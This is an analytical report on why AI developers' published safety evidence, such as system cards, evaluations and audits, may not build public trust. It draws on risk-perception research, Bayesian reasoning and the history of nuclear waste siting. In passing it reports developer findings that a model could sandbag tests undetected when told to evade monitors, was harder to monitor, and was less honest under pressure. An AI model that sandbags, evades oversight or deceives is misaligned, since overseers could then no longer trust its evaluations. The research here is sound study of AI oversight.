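# Why technical safety evidence may not build public trust in AI developers

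## What trust in an AI developer is, and what safety evidence developers offer

AI developers, the companies that build and release the most advanced AI models, publish a large amount of technical safety evidence, meaning test results, risk assessments and audit findings intended to show that a model is safe enough. They do this partly because some laws now require it and partly because they hope it will earn the public's trust. Older disputes over technology give some reason to doubt that it will. The nuclear industry and the makers of genetically modified (GM) food could also cite favourable findings by experts, but much of the public continued to distrust both industries.

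On September 1, 2026, the developer Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report of more than 200 pages published with the model, gives its scores on two long tests of planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The model may be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic nevertheless judges the risk of catastrophe in this area to be low, though not negligible, because of the protections around the model. Almost no reader can repeat this work, and several of the scores come from an earlier version without the trained safeguards, which the public cannot use, so readers have to decide whether to believe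 Anthropic.

### Trust, trustworthiness, confidence and acceptance

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot check, and it rests on beliefs about that party's ability, goodwill and honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who trusts accepts some risk that the other party will not do what they depend on it to do. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trust differs from reliance because a failure can betray people who trusted, rather than merely disappoint them. On her view, people who monitor and constrain another party may rely on it, but they do not trust it.

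Outsiders need to trust AI developers because they can check so little of what developers do. If they could check everything, they would have little need for trust, and safety evidence would replace trust instead of building it.

Risk researchers use a plainer definition. In a 2000 paper that the archival research project InterPARES Trust quotes, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth described social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment or medicine. This definition fits AI developers well enough, since most people will never deal with the staff who decide on a release.

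Trustworthiness means deserving to be relied on, whether or not anyone relies on you. Philosophers agree that it requires the competence and willingness to do what others depend on you to do, but they disagree about whether it also requires the right motive, such as caring about those people. A developer with careful staff and honest reports may deserve trust without getting it, while a charming chatbot may win trust that its maker has done nothing to earn. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) worried about the latter case and recommended that users approach such systems with "hopeful skepticism" rather than trust.

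Confidence is an expectation, based on past performance, that something will work as before. A programmer whose chatbot has produced working code every day for a year has good grounds for confidence about tomorrow. But that record is little evidence of whether the company would admit to a dangerous flaw. Trust and confidence are harder to separate in a questionnaire than in theory, because "I trust this company" may mean either. *Trust and Confidence* (Siegrist, 2010) discusses the difficulty of keeping the two concepts apart in research.

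Acceptance is the willingness to use, permit or live beside a technology, and it can exist without trust in the maker. Someone may use a chatbot daily because an employer expects it, or because it saves an hour, and still believe that the company would hide bad news. Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society at Lancaster University, described a similar state of mind in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006). He called it "as-if trust", in which people know that they depend on expert institutions, see no way out, and reluctantly acquiesce. He listed inferring attitudes from behaviour among scientists' misunderstandings of the public. By the same reasoning, the number of people who use a chatbot measures acceptance but does not show whether they trust its developer.

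People can also trust a model, its developer and the regulator to different degrees. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what people intended. That figure describes the model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published a figure twice as bad, or whether a regulator would have made it do so. A person might expect the model to behave well, suspect the company of selective reporting, and count on the authorities to catch it. Wynne made a related point about scientists, that even when an individual's motives are good, the public may have good reason for mistrust if weakly policed commercial interests drive the institution.

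### What developers publish, and for whom

Most of the evidence begins as an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations run automatically, like the virus-planning tests, while others need people. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence work out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, the level at which the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic also tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. The model met all five criteria for one virus out of ten, but Anthropic doubts that the test is very informative about whether such designs would work in a living system, and plans to drop it.

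These mixed results require judgement, and informed people judge them differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reads these reports closely for a specialist audience, called Anthropic's risk assessments of its next model "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he granted that the decisions were mostly good. He agreed that the new model had not crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons. He rejected the conclusion that it had not crossed the threshold for automating research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the September card, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which was one of its two reasons. Mowshowitz has read many such reports and still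 disagrees with the developer on a central judgement, and a lay reader has much less to go on.

The developer gathers its evaluations into a system card, which it writes, pays for and publishes with the model. OpenAI described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before release. OpenAI collects these cards on a public web page, *Deployment safety*, whose stated aim is to share the technical work behind the company's systems, including test results and the risks it measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI that could improve itself, the company's internal use of the models, and safeguards.

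Each developer sets thresholds in advance for what counts as dangerous, in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels such as High and Critical, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic has a second framework that documents how it meets legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

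The developer therefore sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of all its models together, has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good technical reasons for such changes, since models quickly become too capable for existing tests, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a change fixes a flawed threshold or just suits the developer. The public gets a redacted version of the report.

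These documents are publicly available but not written for a general audience. Their likely readers are specialists, regulators and, later on, perhaps a court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarked that a lot of material has to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong", and skipped it. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra is a real attempt at something shorter, with seven main points and a link to the full card, but it still uses specialist terms such as "steganographic CoT reasoning" and "Pareto improvement".

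Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that it could underperform on tests without being detected when instructed to evade the company's monitors. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Readers with no technical training can notice that a company has published something against its own interest, and may reasonably think better of the company, but they cannot tell whether it has left anything out.

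Tests by outside bodies should help with that, but they remain the smaller part of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timetable of such work. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early variant, with the separate filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. The test improved the product, as OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards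 had refused them all along. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on November 13, four days before the release, and published a summary on December 2, fifteen days after the release.

SecureBio's timetable is public, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to inside information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An outsider often cannot tell who paid for the work. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by the company being examined a threat to independence and want alternatives explored urgently. They warn that published material rarely shows whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

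They propose audits, in which an outside party with deep access examines a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard. Some of the authors work at organisations that assess AI developers, so they have a stake in the proposal. Although they favour more scrutiny, their central claim is that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because much of the detail is legitimately confidential and only an expert can interpret the rest.

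Carson and colleagues complained in May 2025 that many governments let AI companies dictate the terms of disclosure. Legal requirements such as California's have since limited companies' freedom to set those terms, but have not ended it.

### The deficit model

The hope that safety reports will create trust often rests on an older idea, which social scientists call the deficit model. It holds that people distrust a technology because they lack information about it, so informing them will remove the distrust.

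Wynne traced the first explicit statements of this idea to the growing opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts began to distinguish "objective" risk, which they believed they understood, from the public's "perceived" risk. They complained that people feared routine emissions from power plants more than driving a car, although the emissions were less dangerous. In a 1985 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, extended this worry to policies that depend on science, arguing that public ignorance of science kept citizens from making mature decisions about them. In the 1990s, European surveys suggested that more than 30 per cent of the public believed that only genetically modified (GM) tomatoes contain genes, and many scientists concluded that ignorance explained the opposition to GM crops.

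Wynne considered the ignorance normal, among scientists too, but rejected it as an explanation. When nuclear experts defined risk as deaths from a plant's routine emissions, they left out long-term waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties, all of which people had reason to care about. Someone could accept every figure about emissions and still object to the programme. Wynne called the deficit model an "alibi" because describing that person as misinformed let the institution avoid questions about its own conduct.

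Wynne also charged that institutions keep reviving the model after abandoning it. A UK House of Lords committee abandoned it in 2000 in favour of dialogue with the public, but Wynne listed five versions in use from about 1990 on. In one, the public lacks scientific knowledge. In another, it lacks trust, which more transparency or explanation will restore. In the other three, it fails to understand that science cannot offer certainty, that "real" science is not responsible for how others apply it, or that the technology has benefits. Robert May, a chief scientific adviser to the UK government, made the complaint about certainty when he blamed an "erroneous expectation" of a risk-free life. Wynne said there was little evidence that the public demanded zero risk. He argued that fieldwork with open questions had found people who expected surprises and distrusted institutions that spoke as if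 risk assessment had covered everything. Most did not want the technology stopped, but they wanted the institution to admit what it could not foresee, to have an accountable plan for surprises, and to let others debate the purposes and interests behind the work.

The habit continued after his paper. In a published debate on nuclear emergencies, Schmid (2016) replied to two contributors who still proposed to restore trust by educating the public about safety features. She objected that winning trust doesn't entitle anyone to act as they please, and that a distrustful public might even be an asset.

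Of Wynne's five versions of the deficit model, the belief that transparency will restore trust comes closest to what AI developers do when they publish system cards. The fit is loose, because a developer that reports its model's growing ability to evade monitoring is admitting a limit of its own control, which is part of what Wynne said people ask for. His paper is an interpretive essay that draws on fieldwork by others, and it does not measure how much of the distrust comes from institutional conduct. His category is also so broad that almost any claim about what the public has misunderstood, even a true one, could count as a revival of the deficit model. His argument gives reason to doubt that information cures distrust, but it does not establish how much effect information has.

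### The argument in premises

The doubt about safety evidence can be stated as a short argument:

1. Lay people cannot assess technical safety evidence for themselves.
2. They therefore judge its source: whether the developer is competent and honest, and whether it wants what they want (a judgement that researchers call value similarity).
3. Technical results carry little information about the developer's motives.
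4. So technical results alone will move trust little.

Comprehension tests and comparisons of lay and expert judgement can show whether lay people are able to assess the evidence. Experts do not always judge better. Schmid describes Wynne's study of sheep farmers in northwest England after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The farmers knew how their animals grazed and remembered earlier incidents at the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, and they made more relevant and accurate predictions than scientists who had looked only at how the soil would dilute the contamination. Local knowledge may help less often with AI models, although heavy users learn things about a model's behaviour that a test can miss.

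People who cannot judge the evidence may judge its source instead, but they may also go by their own experience with the product or what friends think, or pay no attention at all. Surveys that measure trust alongside perceived competence and shared values can show which beliefs go along with trust, and experiments that attribute an identical finding to different sources can show whether the source affects how people respond. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that motives count for at least as much as ability. If people trusted developers mainly for their competence, a run of good test results ought to raise trust.

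The claim that results reveal little about motives is the hardest to reconcile with current system cards, because the cards include unfavourable findings. Experiments could compare how people respond to a developer's good news and to its admission of a fault, or to a favourable result from the developer and the same result from an independent body.

The most direct evidence for this report's conclusion comes from experiments that give some people safety information, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' trust. These experiments are usually brief, and the stakes for participants are low. Histories of places where governments tried to put nuclear waste cover real stakes over many years, but so much else was happening that the effect of a safety study is hard to isolate. Polls on AI companies can track trust over time, but hardly any respondents will have opened a system card.

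## Theories of why a good safety result may not produce trust

A favourable safety result can fail to build trust for several reasons. It may address only some of people's worries. It may show that a company is competent without showing that its intentions are good. Good news may affect trust less than bad news. Readers may also reasonably suspect that the company would have published a similar report about a dangerous product. Psychologists developed most of these explanations by studying nuclear power, food and chemicals, so applying them to AI developers requires some extrapolation.

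### What people count as risk

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. *Rating the Risks* reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest. A group of experts ranked it 20th, as Slovic recalled in *The Psychology of Risk* (2010). But the experts saw some items as riskier than lay people did, ranking X-rays 7th while a lay group ranked them 22nd.

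The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Slovic points out that lay people give figures fairly close to the technical ones when researchers ask them to estimate annual deaths. Ignorance of the death toll therefore explains little of the difference, and lay people were rating something else in addition to deaths.

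The researchers had participants rate each item on nine characteristics. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People dreaded its risks and thought them involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from average ratings of dread and of the chance that a mishap would kill, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings.

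One finding fits the deficit model better. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year. This was partly a disagreement about facts, and information might have narrowed it.

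A safety report usually assesses risk as experts define it. A reader can believe Anthropic's judgement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe and still resent having no say in its release and no way to avoid the consequences. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, people deciding whether a risk is acceptable consider who decides, who controls the danger and who bears it, as well as how large it is. Even the choice of statistic involves values. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per employee. Slovic used this example to show that the right measure depends on whether one speaks for the nation or for the miners. He therefore found it unsurprising that experts who recite risk statistics often do little to change people's attitudes.

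*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how the public and academic AI experts weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It notes that, with many earlier technologies, people who considered a technology useful also tended to consider it safe. If that holds for AI, a chatbot that saves someone an hour a day may reduce their sense of danger more than a test result would, although a correlation can't show which belief came first.

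The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized this research tradition for years. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argued that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers had measured dread badly. This is compatible with the almost perfect prediction in *Rating the Risks*, because that paper predicted which hazards a group would, on average, find riskier. Predicting which individuals will worry about a particular hazard is much harder, and a developer that hopes to reassure people needs to know about individuals. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, also proposed a factor missing from the standard scales, the feeling that a technology tampers with nature.

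Sjöberg also disputed the idea that experts are objective about risk. He reported that experts perceive most risks much as the public does, and rate them far lower only when they are responsible for managing them. If he is right, low risk ratings from a developer's safety staff need a second opinion, because those staff are responsible for managing the risks they rate.

Research on perceived risk therefore gives good reason to think that a low probability of harm addresses only part of people's worry. It is less informative about trust, since someone may be sure that a company is honest and still dread what it is building. Better evidence of honesty would not make that person accept the technology either.

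### Shared values and past performance

Someone who accepts a test result may still wonder what the company will do when safety becomes expensive. The theory of value similarity, which Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed in the 1990s, holds that people who cannot follow a technical argument trust an organisation that seems to share their aims. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, linked this kind of trust to how people judge a technology's risks and benefits.

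Earle and Siegrist later combined this kind of trust in a model with confidence, which is based on past performance. Both affect whether people cooperate, for example by accepting a new facility. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, points out that, in the model, trust also affects confidence. People who believe that a company shares their aims will judge its record more favorably than people who do not.

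A good evaluation result is a record of past performance. On this model, it may make people more confident that an AI system will behave as it did in the test, but it gives them little reason to change their opinion of the developer's aims. People who already distrust the developer may not gain much confidence either, because they doubt the record. They should learn more from a decision that costs the developer money. If a company delayed a profitable release because of a bad result, outsiders would learn something about its priorities that they could not learn from a score of 0.81 on a virus-planning test.

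Surveys give this account some support. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reviewed studies that had linked trust to many qualities, from expertise to sympathy, and found that these reduce to roughly three: knowledge, care for the public, and openness. In their own postal surveys about mobile phones and polluted building land, people trusted scientists and doctors more than business and government. People generally think that company experts know about the risks, but doubt that they act in the public interest or are frank about what they know. If so, further proof of competence addresses a quality that people already believe companies have. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* cites a similar finding by Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) that trust in industry was associated with the belief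 that it showed concern and care.

All such surveys have trouble showing whether perceived shared values lead to trust, because a person who trusts a company for some other reason may conclude that it shares their values. *Trust and the communication of flood risks* places value similarity before trust in its statistical model, so its results cannot test that order. They do show that the effects of trust depend on whom people trust. Residents who trusted their local government perceived less danger of flooding in their municipality (a standardised coefficient of −0.41), while those who trusted emergency volunteers perceived slightly more (0.16). Trust in someone who warns of danger can increase worry, so gaining the public's trust would not necessarily make people less worried about AI.

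Real accidents usually raise doubts about both values and competence. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, considered it plausible that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident damaged trust by making people think less of the operators' ability and see the operators' values as different from their own. They also noted that acceptance of nuclear power fell mainly because people saw fewer benefits in it, and less because they saw more risk. People saw fewer benefits once politicians had promised that clean and affordable alternatives were within reach.

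#### Does trust matter most to people who know little?

If lay people judge the source because they cannot judge the evidence, trust should matter most for hazards they know little about. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) tested this in *Perception of Hazards* by asking 91 people about 25 hazards. Trust in the responsible authorities correlated strongly with perceived risks and benefits for unfamiliar hazards, but there was no significant correlation for familiar ones.

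A much larger study did not reproduce this result. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, set out their method in advance and used nearly the same questions. They collected 35,310 ratings of 33 risks from 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Higher trust was again associated with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger where people felt well informed (−0.18) than where they felt ignorant (−0.15), the reverse of the original finding. The original result may have been due to chance in a small student sample, or the internet may have changed how people use experts.

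Pauer and colleagues also explored whether people rely more on trust when they lack control. They found this pattern, mainly for risks people often encounter in daily life, but the difference was small (−0.13 with little control, −0.10 with more) and they had not specified the analysis in advance. The 33 risks they studied did not include AI. The closest was social media, for which confidence in the regulating authorities averaged 2.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.03 across all the risks.

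Most people lack the training to check a system card, but teaching them more would not necessarily make them rely less on trust. This weakens the argument that people rely on trust because they lack knowledge.

#### Sjöberg's objection

Sjöberg thought that researchers in the field had overrated trust. *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (Sjöberg, 2001) puts the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3, so differences in trust account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in perceived risk. Sjöberg thought that people's belief in the limits of science mattered more. In his surveys, members of the public and politicians thought that technology had many unknown effects, and this belief explained their perceived risk better than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, seemed to believe that little in their field remained unknown.

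His explanation implies that a reader might consider a developer entirely honest and competent and still think that nobody knows how to test for what matters. Neither more tests for known dangers nor an auditor running the same tests would do much to reassure that reader. Anthropic has doubts about whether its DNA-design test is informative, which shows that this attitude is not confined to people who misunderstand science.

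This seems to refute only part of the value similarity theory. Sjöberg and Wester Herber (2008), in *Too much trust in (social) trust?*, argued that trust in science matters more than trust in people and organisations, but they also emphasised perceived antagonism, the belief that the other side has opposed interests and goals. That is hard to distinguish from a belief that the other side has different values. Sjöberg was also explaining perceived risk, whereas a developer may want trust for its own sake. The low correlation he found shows that trust would not reassure people much, but it leaves open whether safety results produce trust. After two decades of further work, Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, conceded part of the point. He concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the studies were surveys that reveal little about causes.

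### Good news and bad news

Other research compares how good and bad news affect trust. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) proposed the asymmetry principle, the hypothesis that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. He and his colleagues asked participants how much each of 45 short statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Some statements were favourable, such as a report that the plant kept good records, and others were unfavourable, such as a report that its records were poor.

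Slovic published only the proportions of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White analysed the full data and confirmed the pattern. On a scale from −7 to +7, unfavourable statements changed trust by an average of −4.73 and favourable ones by +3.07.

Of the favourable news items, the one that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. News that the plant operated according to regulations ranked near the bottom, just above donations to local charities, and a year without problems did only a little better. Most published AI safety evidence resembles these weaker items, and no developer has given a local board the power to switch off its model.

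Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Accidents and lies are specific events, whereas safety is largely the absence of events, so it is hard to say how many positive events one uneventful day at a power plant should count as. People may also find bad news more believable. In a 2001 experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, participants trusted a message that a food colouring was harmful more than a message that it was safe. On this theory, a favourable system card should increase trust slightly at best, and a single scandal could undo the gains from several of them.

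Nuclear power was already unpopular, so participants may have given weight to bad news because it agreed with what they thought. In later experiments, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and two colleagues found that good news had more effect on people who already trusted the industry's managers, while people who distrusted them found bad news more informative.

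White and Eiser then told participants that the same 12 events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news did for pharmaceuticals. In an earlier study of food additives, White and three other colleagues had found that good news also had the larger effect for vitamins. If trust were always easier to destroy than to create, bad news should have had the larger effect regardless of the product.

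Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about events connected with GM food and found partial support for Slovic's claim. Respondents with clear views for or against GM food interpreted the events to suit those views, but bad news still affected undecided respondents more than good news did. This matters because undecided people are the ones a developer has most hope of persuading. Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that the important conditions for maintaining trust in regulation included labelling, consulting the public, and making companies liable for damage.

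Even terrible news can shift opinion less than expected. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident, then surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

The effect of good news on trust may also depend on whether it concerns a policy or a single event. White and Eiser sorted Slovic's statements into these two types, then compared the types in a new experiment. Good news about a policy raised trust about twice as much as good news about an event (1.69 against 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3), and about as much as a bad policy lowered it (1.68). A good event had only about half the effect of a bad one. The experiment had fewer than 40 participants and measured what they said about imaginary managers. Still,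 it suggests that a developer would gain more trust by announcing a binding rule, such as not releasing a model until outsiders have tested it, than by reporting that its latest model passed such tests.

### What a good report is worth as evidence

The explanations so far concern how people feel about a company or how they process news. But a perfectly calm and logical reader might also learn little from a favourable report, because of who wrote it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why:

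posterior odds = prior odds × P(good report if safe) / P(good report if unsafe)

The prior odds express how likely the reader thought the model was to be safe before seeing the report, and the posterior odds express how likely they think it is afterwards. The fraction is the probability of a good report if the model is safe, divided by the probability of a good report if it is unsafe. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, even a carefully prepared report provides almost no evidence that the model is safe.

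In an invented example, a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the prior odds are 1. The reader expects the company to publish a good report in 95 per cent of cases where the model is safe and 80 per cent of cases where it isn't, because the company chooses the tests and wants to sell the product. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a good report raises the reader's belief in safety from 50 per cent to about 54. An independent auditor would pass 90 per cent of safe models but only 20 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio is then 4.5, and a pass would raise the reader's belief from 50 per cent to about 82.

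Suppose the reader suspects that the auditor is captured, meaning that it serves the company it is supposed to examine. If the reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and expects a captured auditor to behave just like the company, then the reader should expect the auditor to pass 92.5 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. The auditor's approval then raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe to only about 65 per cent. If the reader were certain of capture, that figure would fall back to 54 per cent. Brundage and colleagues' concern about auditors who take the company's money is therefore about how much information an audit provides, as well as about appearances.

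| Source of the report (invented figures) | Good report if safe | Good report if unsafe | Belief in safety after a good report | Belief in safety after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent auditor | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Auditor with an even chance of capture | 92.5% | 50% | 65% | 13% |

The last column shows an asymmetry much like Slovic's, even though this reader has no bias towards bad news. The company's good report raises belief in safety by 4 points, while its bad report lowers it by 30, because a company rarely publishes bad news about a product that is fine. The independent auditor's good and bad reports move belief by more similar amounts, 32 and 39 points. This effect may explain much of the asymmetry outside the laboratory, but it can't explain all of Slovic's result, because his participants took the statements about the plant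 as facts and not as claims by its owner.

Publishing more tests helps less than one might hope. Ten good, independent reports that each multiplied the odds by 1.19 would raise a reader's confidence from 50 per cent to about 85. But if the reader suspects that the company would arrange for all ten to look good, together they count for about as much as one report, and the reader's confidence stays near 54 per cent.

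The same figures can be extended to trust in the company itself. The 80 per cent could come from a reader who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company is candid. Suppose a candid company would publish a good report on an unsafe model only 20 per cent of the time, when its tests missed the danger, while any other company would do so 95 per cent of the time. After a good report, the reader's belief that the company is candid falls from 20 per cent to about 13, because a company that is not candid is more likely to publish one. After a bad report, it rises to about 68 per cent. A reader can therefore rationally respond to one favourable report by becoming slightly more sure that the model is safe and slightly less sure that its maker is candid.

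Few people have such numbers in mind, but they need only a rough sense of who had a reason to say what. Eiser and White note that people are likely to see a company that profits from an activity as biased towards supporting it. In *Risk and rationality*, MacGillivray and Pidgeon argue against the idea that lay people must take expertise on faith. People who could never run a trial of GM crops can still examine who designed it, who oversaw it and what assumptions connect its results to a verdict. For an AI evaluation, readers can similarly ask who chose the tests, who paid for them and who could have stopped publication. They need the answers to estimate the two probabilities.

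One experiment doesn't fit the calculation well. White and Eiser described plant managers who had made four kinds of decision: correctly detecting a danger, missing one, raising a false alarm, or correctly judging that all was well. Accuracy made no significant difference to trust overall, although participants who cared only about reliable information should have rewarded it. On average, trust rose slightly in managers who had treated a situation as dangerous, rightly or wrongly, and fell in those who had treated it as safe. Openness about the decision also increased trust. Eiser and White suggest that people see caution as a sign of care for the public, which brings the explanation back to values. The closest equivalent to a favourable safety report in their experiment is a correct judgement that all was well, and managers who made one without telling the public lost trust.

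A more basic objection is that Bayes' rule applies only to "small worlds", in which one can list all the possibilities beforehand. MacGillivray and Pidgeon reply that simplifying assumptions can turn a large world into a small one. The division into "safe" and "unsafe" is such an assumption, and a big one, because people mean many things by risk. The calculation also omits any unsafe outcome that neither the company nor the auditor thought to test for, which was Sjöberg's point.

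### Where the theories predict different things

More than one of these accounts could be true, but they imply different remedies. If a favourable finding came from an independent auditor instead of the developer, the calculation implies that readers would believe it much more, though this gain should shrink if they learned that the developer had paid for the audit. Value similarity implies that independence alone is not enough, and that a consumer group with modest technical skills might persuade people better than an expert firm whose aims seem unlike their own. If the main problem is dread, lack of control or unknown effects, readers could believe the auditor completely and remain almost as worried.

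The theories' predictions differ more when a developer admits that its own model failed a test. The asymmetry principle implies that trust will fall. The calculation implies that people should become less confident in the model's safety and more confident in the company's honesty, so an experiment that measured only one of these beliefs would miss the change in the other. The research on prior attitudes implies that supporters will explain the failure away and opponents will treat it as confirmation of their views. Bayes' rule also allows people with different initial opinions to move further apart, but only if they disagree about something besides the model's safety, such as the source's reliability. If a result from an auditor that both sides considered reliable still moved them further apart, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation.

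The theories also differ on what would happen if a public body gained the authority to withdraw a model while every test result stayed the same. If the perceived-risk account is right, this should reduce worry directly, because people would have some control. If the value-similarity account is right, it should matter most when the developer accepts the change voluntarily, since resisting it would show that the company's aims differ from the public's. If the Bayesian account is right, it should increase trust only to the extent that the threat of withdrawal makes a misleading report less likely.

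## Case histories of nuclear waste siting

Only some communities near proposed nuclear waste sites have had the power to stop a project regardless of what its safety studies showed. Most countries with a lot of used reactor fuel plan a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres underground where operators will leave the waste permanently in sealed containers. Engineers have produced extensive safety evidence for nearly all of these projects, but governments have differed much more in what else they offered the people living nearby.

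### Nevada

A US law of January 1983 committed the federal government to finding a site for nuclear waste. According to the Council of State Governments' *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions*, the original plan was to open one repository in 1998 and another in 2006. By 1986 the Department of Energy had narrowed the choice to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and all three governors sued. Congress ended the comparison in 1987 by removing Texas and Washington from the list. The remaining site was Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic ash about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada had no nuclear power plant. The state could object to the final choice, but Congress could overrule the objection, and did so in 2002.

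Many specialists considered the danger trivial. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, quoted one, H. W. Lewis, who called disposing of such waste "a non-risk". But in November 1989 the department admitted it was dissatisfied with its technical assessments of the mountain and essentially started again. The following July a board of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, accused the department of promising unattainable levels of safety on an unrealistic schedule. The board did not think the remaining uncertainties made the risk significant, but it wanted the department to admit them and to change the design as it learned more. Slovic and colleagues suspected that such admissions would increase public concern, but Wynne thought people wanted institutions to make them.

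In the autumn of 1989, 69.4 per cent of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository and 14.4 per cent said they would vote for it. Almost three quarters wanted the state to keep fighting it even if that meant turning down federal benefits. By 1991, 80.2 per cent said they would vote against it. Over the same period, trust in the Department of Energy and in the federal agency that would license the site fell, while trust in Nevada's governor rose.

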